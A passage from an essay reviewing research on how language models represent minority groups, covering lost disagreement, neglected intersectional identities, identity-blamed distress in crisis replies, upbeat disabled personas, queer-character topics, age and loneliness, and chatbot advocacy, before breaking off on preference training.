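In one task, Murthy and colleagues simulated 150 people per model and asked each person twice to name the colour that goes best with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation". This let them compare how much answers differed between people with how much they differed between one person's two attempts. If the two amounts are the same, the simulated population behaves like a single person answering repeatedly. Real participants scored 15.82 on the resulting measure, and no model came close. The preference-trained models usually scored the same as or lower than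 their counterparts without that training, with an exception among models built on Google's Gemma.

In the other task, people and models judged which of two things was more like a third, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. From the answers, Murthy and colleagues estimated the probability that a population holds more than one concept of the same thing. For people, it was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for American politicians, about whom one would expect more disagreement. For the models, it was generally no higher for politicians than for animals. Preference training again tended to reduce variety, and a few models without it matched the human level.

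Neither task has much to do with marginalised groups, and all ten models were small, so the study supports the general mechanism more than any claim about a particular group. For the word "skin", some of the models gave a wider range of tones than the human participants, who mostly chose lighter ones. The models' greater variety was arguably an improvement in this case, since a narrow sample of people can also leave out differences within a group.

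A user who knows that a minority view exists might ask the model for it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether this still works after one-sided training. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two possible answers that express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. They then trained copies of three models to favour one side. The copies soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also failed more often to give the other side's answer when the prompt described that side and told them to follow it. In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify which answer expressed the other side.

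A little extra training in matching answers to values restored both abilities to above 90 per cent in one model. The effect may also be much weaker in commercial chatbots, because Dierking and colleagues deliberately made their training one-sided, while commercial developers combine many aims. Still, the experiment gives reason to doubt that asking a model for the minority's opinion will always produce it.

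### Why asking again doesn't restore disagreement

A researcher who collects more answers from the same model can estimate its probabilities more precisely, but the extra answers don't change them. In the calculation with the 80 to 20 split, she would need more than 700,000 answers for an even chance of seeing the minority's answer at least once. With a less extreme model she would see it sooner, but still not learn how many real people hold that view.

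Suchecki and Florès measured how much variety comes from asking a model the same question repeatedly. They put 15 questions to GPT-5-mini three times for each of 1,000 personas, and all three answers were identical in 58 per cent of cases. The 31 attributes in each persona, such as age, country and personal values, predicted only about 19 per cent of the variation in real people's answers. The other 81 per cent came from factors the attributes left out, including people's histories and moods, and from measurement error. Repeating the questions produced only 12 per cent as much variation as this unexplained 81 per cent.

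The models' answers also varied less than real people's. About 20 per cent of the real respondents were not at all interested in politics, compared with only 0.1 per cent of the synthetic ones. A synthetic respondent's answer to one question was easier to predict from their other answers. Across the 15 questions, real people's answers varied in nearly ten roughly independent ways, while the models' varied in about five.

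On some questions, however, synthetic answers varied more than real ones. When asked whether obedience is among the most important things for children to learn, the models relied heavily on the persona's stated attitude to following rules, so personas with different attitudes differed much more in their answers than real people do. The total spread of answers can therefore look realistic even when personas with the same profile nearly all agree.

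Users can raise the randomness of a model's output, but Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) suggest in *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* that this may not help much, because it may add uncertainty to every word at once. By contrast, two blind residents who disagree about a bus stop disagree for particular reasons, and may agree about most other things.

### Personas with two identities

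A single round of a large Pew survey includes only about thirty Black Republicans, so it is tempting to simulate more of them with a language model. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) tested whether a model uses both facts when told that a person is Black and Republican.

They took 15 rounds, or waves, of Pew's American Trends Panel from 2017 to 2021 and calculated how every subgroup of at least 20 people had answered each question. Each subgroup was defined by up to three of seven characteristics: age, gender, race, income, party, religion and education. Eight models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, then received the same questions. For each question, the model had to distribute 1,000 imaginary people with the given profile across the possible answers. The study produced about 21 million such distributions.

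Rennard and Xypolopoulos describe how a group differs from the public with a steering vector, which is the group's distribution of answers minus the whole population's. One question asked how much people worried about paying their bills. The shares answering "a lot", "a little" and "not at all" were 0.34, 0.40 and 0.26 in the population, and 0.12, 0.43 and 0.45 among people earning $100,000 or more. Subtracting gives a steering vector of (−0.22, +0.03, +0.19). (Rennard and Xypolopoulos give the last two as 0.02 and 0.20, presumably because they subtracted before rounding.)

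The size of the difference is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the changes with their signs ignored:

½ × (0.22 + 0.03 + 0.19) = 0.22

The sum is halved because anyone who changes answers would otherwise be counted twice, once under the old answer and once under the new one. A distance of 0.22 means that 22 per cent of the high earners would have to change their answers for the group to match the population. GPT-4o-mini's answers for high earners differed from the population's in roughly the right direction, but the distance was 0.55, 2.5 times the real one. On a question about job worries, Hispanic respondents differed from the population by 0.23, yet the model gave them exactly the same answers as an average American.

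### A contest between one identity and two

Rennard and Xypolopoulos used a model's errors to find out which identities it had used. They calculated its error for each group by subtracting the group's real distribution of answers from the model's distribution. If a model makes one characteristic error for women and another for Black people, its answers as a Black woman should contain both errors when it uses both identities, and only the corresponding error when it uses one.

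Suppose a question has three possible answers, and the model's error is (+0.10, −0.10, 0) for women, (0, +0.10, −0.10) for Black people and (+0.09, −0.08, −0.01) for Black women. The sum of the first two errors is (+0.10, 0, −0.10). Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The error for Black women has a similarity of about 0.99 with the error for women, but only 0.59 with the sum. The closer match with the error for women suggests that the model answered much as it would for any woman.

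Rennard and Xypolopoulos held this contest for every pair of identities on every question. A single identity beat the combination in 75 to 82 per cent of contests, depending on the model. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did no better than the older models.

These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what a model that really used both identities would score. The test compares the combination of two identities with whichever single identity fits better, so a single identity often wins by chance when the model's answers are noisy. Rennard and Xypolopoulos therefore constructed artificial cases in which they knew whether one or both identities were used. They took GPT-4o-mini's real errors for single identities, either combined them or kept only one, and added the random variation they had observed across repeated runs of the model. The table compares the model with these artificial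 cases and includes a similar test with three identities.

| What the contest counts | If the model used every identity | GPT-4o-mini | If the model used only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identities: wins for a single identity | 40.3% | 78.4% | 84.3% |
| Three identities: wins for the full combination | 67.2% | 7.8% | 6.6% |

On a scale from 0 (the model used both identities fully) to 1 (it used only one), GPT-4o-mini scored (78.4 − 40.3) ÷ (84.3 − 40.3), or 0.87, for two identities. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos repeated the calculation with each model's own random variation, the eight models scored between 0.83 and 0.95.

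The contest would be unfair if real people's opinions didn't combine by addition either, so Rennard and Xypolopoulos checked this on subgroups of at least 100 people. They used steering vectors because real groups have no "error". The combination won 44.4 per cent of the time, close to the 49.3 per cent expected from perfect addition with the same sampling noise. For GPT-4o-mini, it won 9.3 per cent of the time on the same cases, compared with an expected 29.7 per cent under perfect addition. Real groups also moved further from the average American with each added identity, as expected if the differences add up.

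### Which identity disappears

A model that could use only one identity would ideally keep the one that affected people's answers more. The eight models did so in 53 to 58 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 to 52 per cent expected by chance.

The models were especially likely to drop race and religion, which had the largest effects on real opinion. They kept race about 9.5 percentage points less often than its effect on real opinion warranted and religion 5 points less often, but kept gender 12.5 points too often. The figure for race is an average, and the results differed between racial groups. GPT-4o-mini kept "Black" and "Asian" 19 points too rarely and "Hispanic" 22 points too rarely, but "White" 16 points too often. Among religions, "Jewish" was kept 23 points too rarely and "Protestant" 6 points too often.

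In Llama-3.1-8B, Rennard and Xypolopoulos found nearly the same neglect of race and religion before any preference training as after it, and a more limited check on Mistral-7B gave a similar result. The neglect in these two models therefore probably comes from the original training text. Preference training was a plausible cause because developers teach chatbots to be careful about both subjects. Developers don't publish the equivalent early versions of GPT-5.5 or Claude, so nobody outside the companies can run this comparison on them.

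Changing the prompt did not help. Telling GPT-4o-mini to combine both identities moved the share of single-identity wins from 79.4 to 79.5 per cent, and asking it to reason step by step moved it to 79.0. In Claude Haiku 4.5, the same instructions raised the share from 79.7 per cent to 83.1 and 85.5 respectively, which was slightly worse. Having models play one person at a time, instead of distributing 1,000 people, gave results in the same range.

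### How far the result reaches

Using both identities would not by itself make the models accurate. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos added up GPT-4o-mini's answers for single identities, the average distance from the real answers of people with both identities was 0.247, slightly worse than the 0.238 for the model's unaided answers. The same addition using real survey answers for each identity gave 0.062. Most of the inaccuracy therefore comes from getting the single identities wrong. Losing the second identity adds almost no error at present, and it matters mainly because it leaves out the people who hold both.

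Another of their findings seems to contradict Wang and colleagues. Within each group, GPT-4o-mini's imaginary people were spread more widely across the answers than real people were. The method probably explains much of the difference. A model asked to distribute 1,000 people can put some under every answer, while a model asked to be one person has to choose a single answer. Rennard and Xypolopoulos note that answers were more concentrated when the model played one person at a time. A model can therefore show too little disagreement or too much, depending on how a researcher asks.

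All the questions had a fixed set of answer options, and the results cover only English-language surveys in one country. The latest survey dates from 2021, so changes in opinion since then may account for some of the models' error. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 answered questions from only two of the 15 survey waves, and those two dealt mainly with local crime and with science.

The personas were also very short. Suchecki and Florès, by contrast, gave their models 31 attributes, and the answers to a typical question depended on about seven of them, slightly more than real people's answers did. They measured which attributes explained differences across thousands of personas, not whether an answer combined two identities, so both studies can be right. But the limit of one or two identities may not apply to a persona that includes a person's values as well as her demographic labels.

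### People who belong to two marginalised groups

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term intersectionality in a 1989 article on race and sex in American discrimination law. People with more than one marginalised identity, such as Black women, can face problems that are missed when each identity is considered separately. Wang and colleagues connect flattening to this history, because treating women as all alike has often meant overlooking how Black women's lives differ from White women's.

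Suppose some of the town's blind residents speak Bengali and little English. The chatbot's list of blind people's needs includes spoken announcements, on the assumption that they will be in English. A list for Bengali speakers might include translated leaflets, which a blind person can't read. If the officer asked about blind Bengali speakers and received either list, she would plan a service they could not use.

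Combining the two lists would not help these residents either, because neither includes announcements in Bengali. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that survey opinions add up well across identities, but they say explicitly that this does not test Crenshaw's account of how people experience oppression. A model that passed their test could still miss a need that arises only from a combination of identities.

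Errors about such people are also harder to notice, since an ordinary survey of the town might not include a single blind Bengali speaker.

Ramsoomair (2025), in *Pressing Matters*, gives another reason to care about lost disagreement. She uses the philosopher José Medina's term "epistemic friction" for the productive tension between people who see things differently. Marginalised people often notice where the accepted account of the world fails to match their lives, and because they face different combinations of oppression, they notice different things. Ramsoomair argues that language models remove this friction, and with it a way of discovering what everyone else has missed. Her argument is philosophical, and she does not measure how much people fail to learn. The objection from the resident who counts stops illustrates the argument, because it shows that extra stops can make a service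 harder for some blind people to use, which a sighted planner might never have considered.

### Whether every representative has to summarise

A defender of language models could reply that human representatives flatten groups too. Alcoff says that anyone who describes people makes them seem more unified than they are. A delegate from a blind residents' association can't repeat everything forty members told her, and the council would not want her to. Wang and colleagues accept that condensing knowledge into a few answers is not harmful in itself and is arguably part of what makes these models useful.

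But a short summary can include disagreement, as in "Most members want a stop at the clinic, but some who count stops are against it." If the delegate leaves out the second half, the members who objected can complain, and if a councillor asks her about objections, she can report real ones. A chatbot may also list objections when asked, but without evidence from the town, nobody can tell how many residents, if any, hold them.

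Unlike a delegate's speech, a set of synthetic responses also appears to show how opinion divides within a group. A buyer who receives 1,000 separate answers will naturally count them and treat the proportions as evidence of that division.

The defence works better when the officer wants only the most common request and labels it as such in her report, because she then loses little if the model can't show her the rest. These studies also don't establish that models summarise worse than people. Rennard and Xypolopoulos compared the models with survey data, not with officials or delegates describing the same groups, who might also overlook race when describing Black Republicans.

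## Needs and troubles that models attribute to groups

A summary can represent a group's disagreements fairly and still list troubles its members don't have, or leave out ones they do. Alcoff warned that people who speak for others partly construct the needs and identities they describe. A language model can do the same when an official asks it what a group needs, or when it responds to a person who has just described her own troubles. Researchers have measured the second case most closely.

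### Distress blamed on identity

In November 2026, Goel and colleagues published an audit that used real social media posts by people in distress. One forum provided 654 posts by people in acute crisis and 153 by people who described loneliness but showed no sign of immediate danger. Another 500 crisis posts came from a second collection. The team left out any post that already mentioned the writer's sexual orientation, gender identity, race, religion, disability or immigration status.

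They then gave each post to the models in 16 versions that differed only in the opening sentence. Nine versions stated a marginalised identity (gay, lesbian, bisexual, trans, Black, Latino, Muslim, disabled or immigrant) and four stated a majority identity (straight, cisgender, White or Christian). Two began "I'm a student" or "I'm a teacher", to show the effect of disclosing any personal fact. The last version had no added sentence.

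Six models replied to every version: Gemini-3.8-Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4-mini and MedGemma, a small medical model. Each replied under two system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives along with a user's message. One prompt asked for a kind, clear and helpful reply. The other, which the team developed with a clinician, told the model to assess how serious the danger was and set out steps for each level. GPT-5-nano then classified the roughly 250,000 replies by whether they presumed or suggested that the writer's identity was a cause of the distress, something the post did not say.

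Under the first prompt, the writer's identity made little difference to how safely the models responded. Refusal rates for marginalised and majority identities differed by no more than 2 percentage points in all but one comparison. The models differed far more from one another. Phi-4-mini recognised the danger in about half of the crisis posts and Gemini in at least 96 per cent, and neither figure varied much with the writer's stated identity. An audit that checked only whether people got help would therefore have found that the models treated the groups almost equally.

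The explanations were less equal. The table covers the 654 crisis posts under the first prompt. The last column shows how often replies suggested a service for people with the stated identity, such as a helpline for transgender people.

| Added sentence | Distress blamed on identity: Gemini | Distress blamed on identity: Qwen | Distress blamed on identity: all six models | Identity-specific service: all six models |
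|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrant | 14.4% | 10.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Trans | 6.9% | 9.9% | 3.5% | 19.0% |
| Black | 5.2% | 6.0% | 2.1% | 8.3% |
| Gay | 4.3% | 4.0% | 1.6% | 18.9% |
| Disabled | 2.5% | 3.4% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| Latino | 3.1% | 2.6% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Muslim | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 8.7% |
| White | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Student | 0.9% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| None | 1.7% | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

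The rate averaged 4.6 per cent for Gemini and 4.8 per cent for Qwen across the nine marginalised identities, and 0.5 per cent for majority identities in both models. The gap was wider in the second collection, where 34 per cent of Gemini's replies to immigrants and 20 per cent of Qwen's blamed immigrant status. The gap was much smaller for GPT-4o-mini, MedGemma and Llama, and Phi-4-mini almost never gave such explanations. Among replies to marginalised writers, these explanations appeared in 5.8 per cent of those to less urgent posts and 1.9 per cent of those to crisis posts on the same forum.

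Most replies did not blame the writer's identity, and some of the smaller figures may be noise. The judge flagged 1.7 per cent of Gemini's replies to posts that stated no identity, a higher rate than for Muslim writers. One of the researchers checked 50 of the judge's decisions, confirming 24 of the 25 attributions it had flagged and finding none in the 25 replies it had passed. That sample is too small to rule out that the judge missed attributions in several per cent of the replies it passed, so the true rates could be higher. The difference between immigrants and White people is too large for noise or missed attributions to explain, unless the judge made very different mistakes about the two groups.

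The models attributed distress to identity more often for immigrants than for any other group, and immigrants were among the least likely to be told about a service for people in their position. This may be partly because the United States has well-known helplines for gay and transgender people, which the models often named.

Opening a message about distress with "I'm an immigrant" can't fully explain why models blame the distress on being an immigrant. A listener might reasonably connect the two, since people usually mention facts because they are relevant. But when "I'm a student" stood in the same place, no model blamed studying in more than 1.4 per cent of replies, even though studying is a common source of distress. The exact rates are still open to question, because real people tend to weave such facts into their story, and Goel and colleagues did not test that.

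With the clinician's prompt, the share of replies to marginalised writers that blamed identity fell to 0.3 per cent on the first forum and 0.8 per cent in the second collection. The prompt doesn't mention identity, but its instructions for a writer in crisis are to send a short message that leads to human help and to avoid counselling. It therefore probably worked by leaving little room for explanations of any kind. The replies also acknowledged writers' identities less often, which may have been a loss for writers whose identity did matter.

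### Compassionate othering

One of the writers was worried about rent and a relationship. The model's reply mentioned "financial worries" when the post began "I'm White", but replaced this with "your immigration status" when the post began "I'm an immigrant". Another writer had always supported friends who didn't notice when the writer needed support in return. The model wrote about one-sided friendships when the post had no added sentence, but when "I'm Black" was added, it wrote that the experience was especially common for Black people, whom others expect to be strong or happy.

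Goel and colleagues call this "compassionate othering". To other someone is to treat them as fundamentally different because of their group. The phrase comes from a 2024 study by Lena Bauer and colleagues, in which medical students wrote stories about refugee patients. The students wrote with concern, but they saw the patients mainly in terms of hardships they assumed refugees had suffered.

A model's assumptions about a group's troubles are harder to detect when they are phrased kindly, because some automatic measures of empathy give a response credit for interpreting what a person is going through. A remark about the burdens of Black people counts as such an interpretation. Goel and colleagues point out that a model could therefore appear more empathetic towards marginalised users partly because it makes more assumptions about them.

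They also cite Alcoff, arguing that the model speaks for the writer and replaces her account with a familiar story about her group. This stretches Alcoff's argument somewhat. Alcoff was mostly concerned with what audiences learn about people who are absent, whereas here the writer has just spoken and is the only one who will read the reply, so no councillor or donor will act on it. Any harm must come through the writer, who may feel misunderstood and stop asking for help, or may start to believe the explanation. That is closer to Joyce Trebilcot's fear that telling a woman what her experience means will interrupt her own effort to understand it.

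The audit did not measure either effect, since nobody in distress read the replies. An explanation that the post doesn't support may still be correct, and a writer who had immigration troubles but hadn't mentioned them might feel finally understood. Nothing in the post showed whether the writer had such troubles, and the reply could have included a question about them.

### Disabled people without money worries

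A model can make the opposite mistake when it writes as a member of a group instead of replying to one. In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral-8x7B each write 360 social media posts as disabled people. One persona was described only as having a disability, and the others had autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy or depression. In each post, the persona introduced themselves and then did one of six things, such as describing the day's activities or asking for advice. Bombieri and colleagues compared these 1,080 posts with 1,250 that disabled people had written on six Reddit forums.

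A program that scores the tone of words classified 96 to 99.7 per cent of each model's posts as positive, but 53 per cent of the real posts as negative. A second program found signs of moderate or severe depression in 47 per cent of the real posts but in none of GPT-4o-mini's, even those it wrote as a person with depression.

Bombieri and colleagues also tested which words distinguished the two sets, using much the same method as Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used for race. Among words with emotional associations, "share", "community", "inclusion" and "journey" were more typical of the models' text, while "job", "pain", "school", "doctor" and "money" were more typical of the real posts. Text that GPT-4o-mini generated in the role of a blind person described the writer as a proud member of the blind community. A real member of the forum for blind people described hating the other blind pupils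 at school and later realising that the hatred was self-directed.

The models' posts typically moved from a challenge, through personal growth, to acceptance. Disabled critics call such stories "inspiration porn" because they use disabled people to encourage everyone else. Readers would learn from the posts that disabled people want inclusion and awareness, but would learn much less about unemployment, debts and medical appointments, which money and public services could help with.

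These figures probably overstate how unhappy disabled people are in general. People often turn to a forum when something has gone wrong, and about a sixth of the real posts came from the depression forum. By contrast, the models had instructions to introduce themselves on social media, where people tend to be cheerful. All three models are also old now.

The posts were also almost all positive when Bombieri and colleagues asked the models to write as "a person", so the cheerfulness wasn't specific to disability. But the subjects differed. Words such as "profession", "career", "productivity", "festival", "adventure" and "dinner" were typical of the posts by unspecified people, while "accessible", "struggle", "proud" and "victory" were typical of the disabled personas. Bombieri and colleagues conclude that the models associate careers and entertainment with people without disabilities rather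 than with disabled people.

The prompts may have contributed to this result. One of the six tasks asked disabled personas to share experiences related to their disability, while the matching task asked the others for experiences related to their "status", a word that could itself lead to talk of careers. The other five tasks were the same for both. The omission still looks serious, because "job" was the word that most distinguished the real posts from the models' version.

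### The subjects queer characters talk about

In *Unequal Voices*, Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar (2025) tested for a similar narrowing in stories about queer people. They gave four open models everyday situations: talking to a landlord, seeing a doctor, chatting with a friend, discussing a problem at work and writing a student a letter of recommendation. They described one person in each situation with a queer identity such as "gay man" or "trans woman", a plain word ("man", "woman" or "person"), or a label such as "straight man" or "cis woman". The last group of labels shows whether the models react to queer identities in particular or to any mention of gender or sexuality.

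A revised version of the study includes a 2026 model, Qwen3.5. For each model and situation, the team collected 18,600 texts and removed the identity terms. A program then sorted the texts into topics, which gave each set of identities a distribution: the share of its texts on each topic. Ghosal and colleagues define topic divergence as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two of these distributions. To calculate it, one first averages the distributions P and Q to get a mixture M, and then measures how far each is from M:

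½ × Σ P(t) log₂(P(t)/M(t)) + ½ × Σ Q(t) log₂(Q(t)/M(t))

The sums run over all topics t. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no topic in common.

If there are only two topics, texts about plain "men" and "women" might be 90% about deadlines and 10% about discrimination, while texts about queer people are split evenly. The mixture is then 70% deadlines and 30% discrimination. The two halves of the formula come to about 0.084 and 0.063, so the topic divergence is about 0.15.

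Ghosal and colleagues found that the topics for queer identities differed from those for both other sets by more than chance would explain. But with so many texts, even a trivial difference would be statistically significant. The scores also can't be compared between models or situations, because the program generated a new list of topics each time. The measure is symmetrical, so it can't show which group has the narrower range.

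Texts about queer people focused on pronouns, discrimination and conflict over identity, even in situations that had nothing to do with these topics. When a friend asked about holiday plans, one model writing as a "cis man" considered a small gathering with his ageing parents. Writing as a gay man, it complained that an aunt had asked whether his boyfriend was "just a friend". At the doctor's, queer patients discussed sexual health or gender transition unusually often, while other patients had a wider range of complaints. Some real doctors ask transgender patients about their transition when they have come about something else, which transgender people call "trans broken arm syndrome". The letters of recommendation shared many themes across all three sets, so mentioning that someone is queer doesn't always change what a model writes about.

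Ghosal and colleagues also asked LGBTQ+ annotators to judge from the text alone whether a character was queer. Three people rated each of 204 texts from Gemma and 204 from Llama, half of them written for queer identities. The team used a statistical model to separate recognisable texts from those where the annotators were guessing, and estimated that 38 per cent of Gemma's queer texts and 74 per cent of Llama's were recognisable. Annotators identified nearly all of those correctly, by the same estimate.

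The study has no reference sample of what queer people say in the same situations, so nobody can tell how much of the divergence is excessive. We should expect some divergence, because queer people do face more discrimination than others and some would bring it up with a friend. Ghosal and colleagues accept that differences should remain where they match documented differences in people's lives.

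### Too much hardship and too little

Goel and colleagues found that models added hardship that writers had not mentioned, while Bombieri and colleagues found that they left out hardship that disabled people frequently wrote about. The model's role probably accounts for much of the difference. A model comforting someone adds hardship as a reason for sympathy, while one introducing itself in public produces something upbeat. The simulated refugee Amina combined hardship with optimism when a reporter asked how she was. She replied that the camp was tough, "but we're staying strong", according to 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees*.

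The direction of the distortion can differ even for the same group. Bombieri and colleagues cite a study in which models answering questionnaires as disabled people reported less education, lower incomes and less satisfaction with life. Training a model to sound less gloomy about disability might therefore correct its questionnaire answers but make its social media posts worse.

In all these errors, models replaced ordinary concerns with ones about identity. They wrote about immigration status instead of rent in one reply, advocacy instead of jobs in the disabled personas' posts, and a family quarrel about sexuality instead of holiday plans. A check that only measured whether models were too negative or too positive would miss this.

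### Lonely old people

A survey measures how common a trouble is better than a forum does, provided it reaches people who would not have posted. In *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?*, Li, Rettinger and Beyer (2026) used the 2022 EU Loneliness Survey to test the familiar belief that older people are lonelier than younger people. The survey asked how often respondents lacked companionship, felt left out and felt isolated. Each answer scores from 1 to 3, for a total of 3 to 9. In France, Italy, Poland and Sweden, people aged 18 to 34 were lonelier on average than people aged 65 or over. A second sample, from online panels, showed the same pattern.

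Li and colleagues questioned three models in two ways. They repeatedly told each model to answer as one respondent of a given age group and country, and separately asked it to estimate the distribution of scores across that whole age group. The table shows average scores for France.

| Source of the scores | Aged 18–34 | Aged 65 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | 5.05 | 4.06 |
| Mistral Small 4, answering as a respondent | 5.09 | 6.02 |
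| GPT-5.6 Terra, answering as a respondent | 5.43 | 5.19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, answering as a respondent | 4.34 | 3.40 |
| Mistral Small 4, estimating the distribution | 4.77 | 4.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, estimating the distribution | 4.95 | 3.99 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, estimating the distribution | 4.48 | 4.11 |

When answering as respondents, Mistral portrayed older people as clearly lonelier than young people in France, Italy and Poland, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so in Italy and Poland. Both were fairly accurate about young people, with errors of about half a point or less, but overstated older people's loneliness by 0.6 to 2 points in every country. DeepSeek correctly ranked the two age groups by loneliness in every country but understated how lonely both were.

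GPT-5.6 Terra's estimate of the distribution for France was almost exactly right, so the model had information about how older French people answer. Its answers didn't reflect that information when it was told to be one of them. For both Mistral and GPT-5.6 Terra, estimating gave a more accurate age gap than role-playing in all four countries. Li and colleagues caution that the two methods also differed in the form of the answer, so role-playing may not be the only cause of the difference. A charity that interviewed synthetic pensioners could still have spent its loneliness funding on the wrong age group.

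### Needs that nobody has compared

The survey covered loneliness, which is a trouble, but did not ask people what they wanted done about it. The most direct test of Alcoff's warning would compare a model's list of a group's needs with a list from the group's members. No such comparison seems to exist for most of the groups that these lists describe.

Research on homelessness shows how easily a model's judgements of need can be compared with those of other outsiders instead of those of the group itself. *Street-Level AI* (2025) examines whether models can judge which of two households should get longer and more intensive help with housing. The households are hypothetical, based on records from St Louis, and the human judgements come from people playing the part of caseworkers. Even a perfect match with these judgements would not show whether the model or the role-players agreed with homeless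 people about who needed help most.

*Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026) reviews research on using models to make websites easier for disabled people to use. In many of the studies, the authors themselves, students or developers stood in for disabled users. Some studies included blind, deaf or hard-of-hearing people, but usually in small numbers, and the review calls direct checks with disabled users "limited and inconsistent".

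Refugees' needs have received more attention, though some of the material is itself synthetic. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) tested how well models sort interview answers by theme, using some transcripts that a model had written. The model wrote as a refugee telling an interviewer which needs aid had not met, with hesitations and simple vocabulary to make the speech realistic. This is a reasonable way to test software, but the transcripts would look like testimony to anyone who came across them without the explanation, even though no refugee had stated the needs in them.

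In *Can AI help us hear communities more clearly and efficiently?*, MacLennan, Haupt and colleagues describe a much better test called SimulacraBench, a competition that the UN refugee agency, UNICEF, the World Bank and others planned to open in August 2026. Teams submit models that predict answers to four UN surveys, which cover tens of thousands of people in 15 countries. The organisers have never released the answers, so a model can't have memorised them, and they run the models themselves and return only a score. They also reward models whose stated confidence matches their accuracy, so answers given a 70 per cent chance should be right about 70 per cent of the time. MacLennan and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong model makes a bad guess look like an official number.

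Surveys of this kind can ask refugees whether they intend to return home and what would make that possible, which is close to asking what they need. But a good score would not show whether a model can identify needs itself, as the council officer's chatbot had to, because the survey supplies the questions. The chatbot could have predicted accurately how many blind residents worry about crossing a busy road and still left the road by the clinic off its list.

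### Models that argue a minority's case

Alcoff's final test concerns the effects of speaking for others, and two recent studies measured effects of a model's advocacy. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026) measured effects only on the audience. In its three experiments, 1,358 people in the United Kingdom and Kenya had short conversations with a chatbot. Depending on their group, the chatbot interviewed participants about their own views, encouraged empathy, corrected false beliefs or led them through a first-person role-play. A control group chatted about everyday life.

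The role-play worked best. Compared with the control group in the first British experiment, it raised willingness to support refugees by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale and support for policies that help them by 5.7 points. The figures for Kenya were 12.6 and 6.0. Correcting false beliefs had a clear effect in Kenya but not in Britain. None of the conversations changed people's perceptions of refugees, such as seeing them as a threat. In a separate British experiment with a follow-up after two weeks, the effects were weaker and not statistically significant.

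The results from Bashardoust and colleagues look promising by the measure Alcoff used for Menchú, who won support for her people abroad. But Menchú knew what her people wanted the support for. Bashardoust and colleagues measured changes in the public, and an audience can sympathise with an advocate's account that the people concerned would reject. Their results therefore can't show whether refugees would recognise the lives in the role-play or choose the same policies.

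The other experiment did measure the effect on the people a model spoke up for, although they were a minority only within the experiment. In *Amplifying Minority Voices*, Lee and Kim (2025) designed a chatbot that presents a dissenter's objections to the rest of the group as if they were the chatbot's own. They hoped dissenters would feel safer if nobody knew the objections were theirs. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested it on 96 Korean participants in 24 groups of four.

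In each group, three people played senior colleagues and one played a junior. Each group chose a team leader in one task and a contractor in the other. Their instructions led the seniors to prefer the safe option and the junior a bolder one, and the juniors believed that their pay depended on the seniors' opinion of them. Every group did one task without AI and the other with a chatbot that added its own counterarguments after every eight messages. In half the groups, the junior could also send the chatbot private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about the private messages.

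The table shows the juniors' average ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Juniors' rating | No AI | Chatbot's own counterarguments | Junior's messages relayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

When the chatbot relayed their messages, the juniors typed somewhat more than they had without AI but, contrary to what Lee and Kim intended, felt less safe, more marginalised and less satisfied. The seniors' ratings hardly varied. Interviews suggest why the juniors felt worse. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." A junior who had expected the chatbot to win her opinion more recognition was intimidated when it did not. Others complained that it had put their ideas too formally, or wondered who would be responsible if its words changed the decision.

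The independent counterarguments made the juniors more satisfied, and some said they no longer felt like the only one who disagreed. The juniors had no personal stake in those arguments, so they weren't hurt when the seniors dismissed one. The chatbot seems to have improved the atmosphere more than it increased the juniors' influence, since about 80 per cent of decisions across the experiment went the seniors' way.

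Kay and colleagues feared that people would give AI too much weight when it contradicts a marginalised group, but in this experiment people gave it too little when it repeated a junior's own opinion. The same audience could do both, accepting a machine's account of a group when it is convenient and dismissing it when it isn't. The experiment also supports Alcoff's view that having people's permission doesn't remove the difficulty of speaking for them. The juniors chose to use the chatbot and supplied the content, but still lost some control over their words and most of the credit for them.

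Only 12 juniors used each version of the chatbot, and they were playing a part for 20 minutes. A blind resident at a council meeting has lived with the problem for years and will have to use the buses afterwards, which could change the results in either direction. Councillors may also find it harder to ignore an objection when they know that the decision will affect someone in the room, and a chatbot that hides who raised the objection removes that advantage.

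## Modelling the preferences of minority users

In the experiment on dissent, the senior colleagues could read the chatbot's objections, although they ignored them. A minority's preferences can also affect a chatbot's answers through its training, where nobody reads them. Developers turn raters' choices into numbers that determine which answers a model learns to give, and how much a minority's preferences count depends on how the developers combine those choices.

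### How choices become rewards

In the simplest form of preference training, a rater picks the better of two answers to a request, and the reward model learns from many such choices to give each answer a score, or reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the selection of answer pairs limits what the reward model can learn. If every rejected answer is obviously bad, the model may learn crude preferences about format but miss subtle factual errors.

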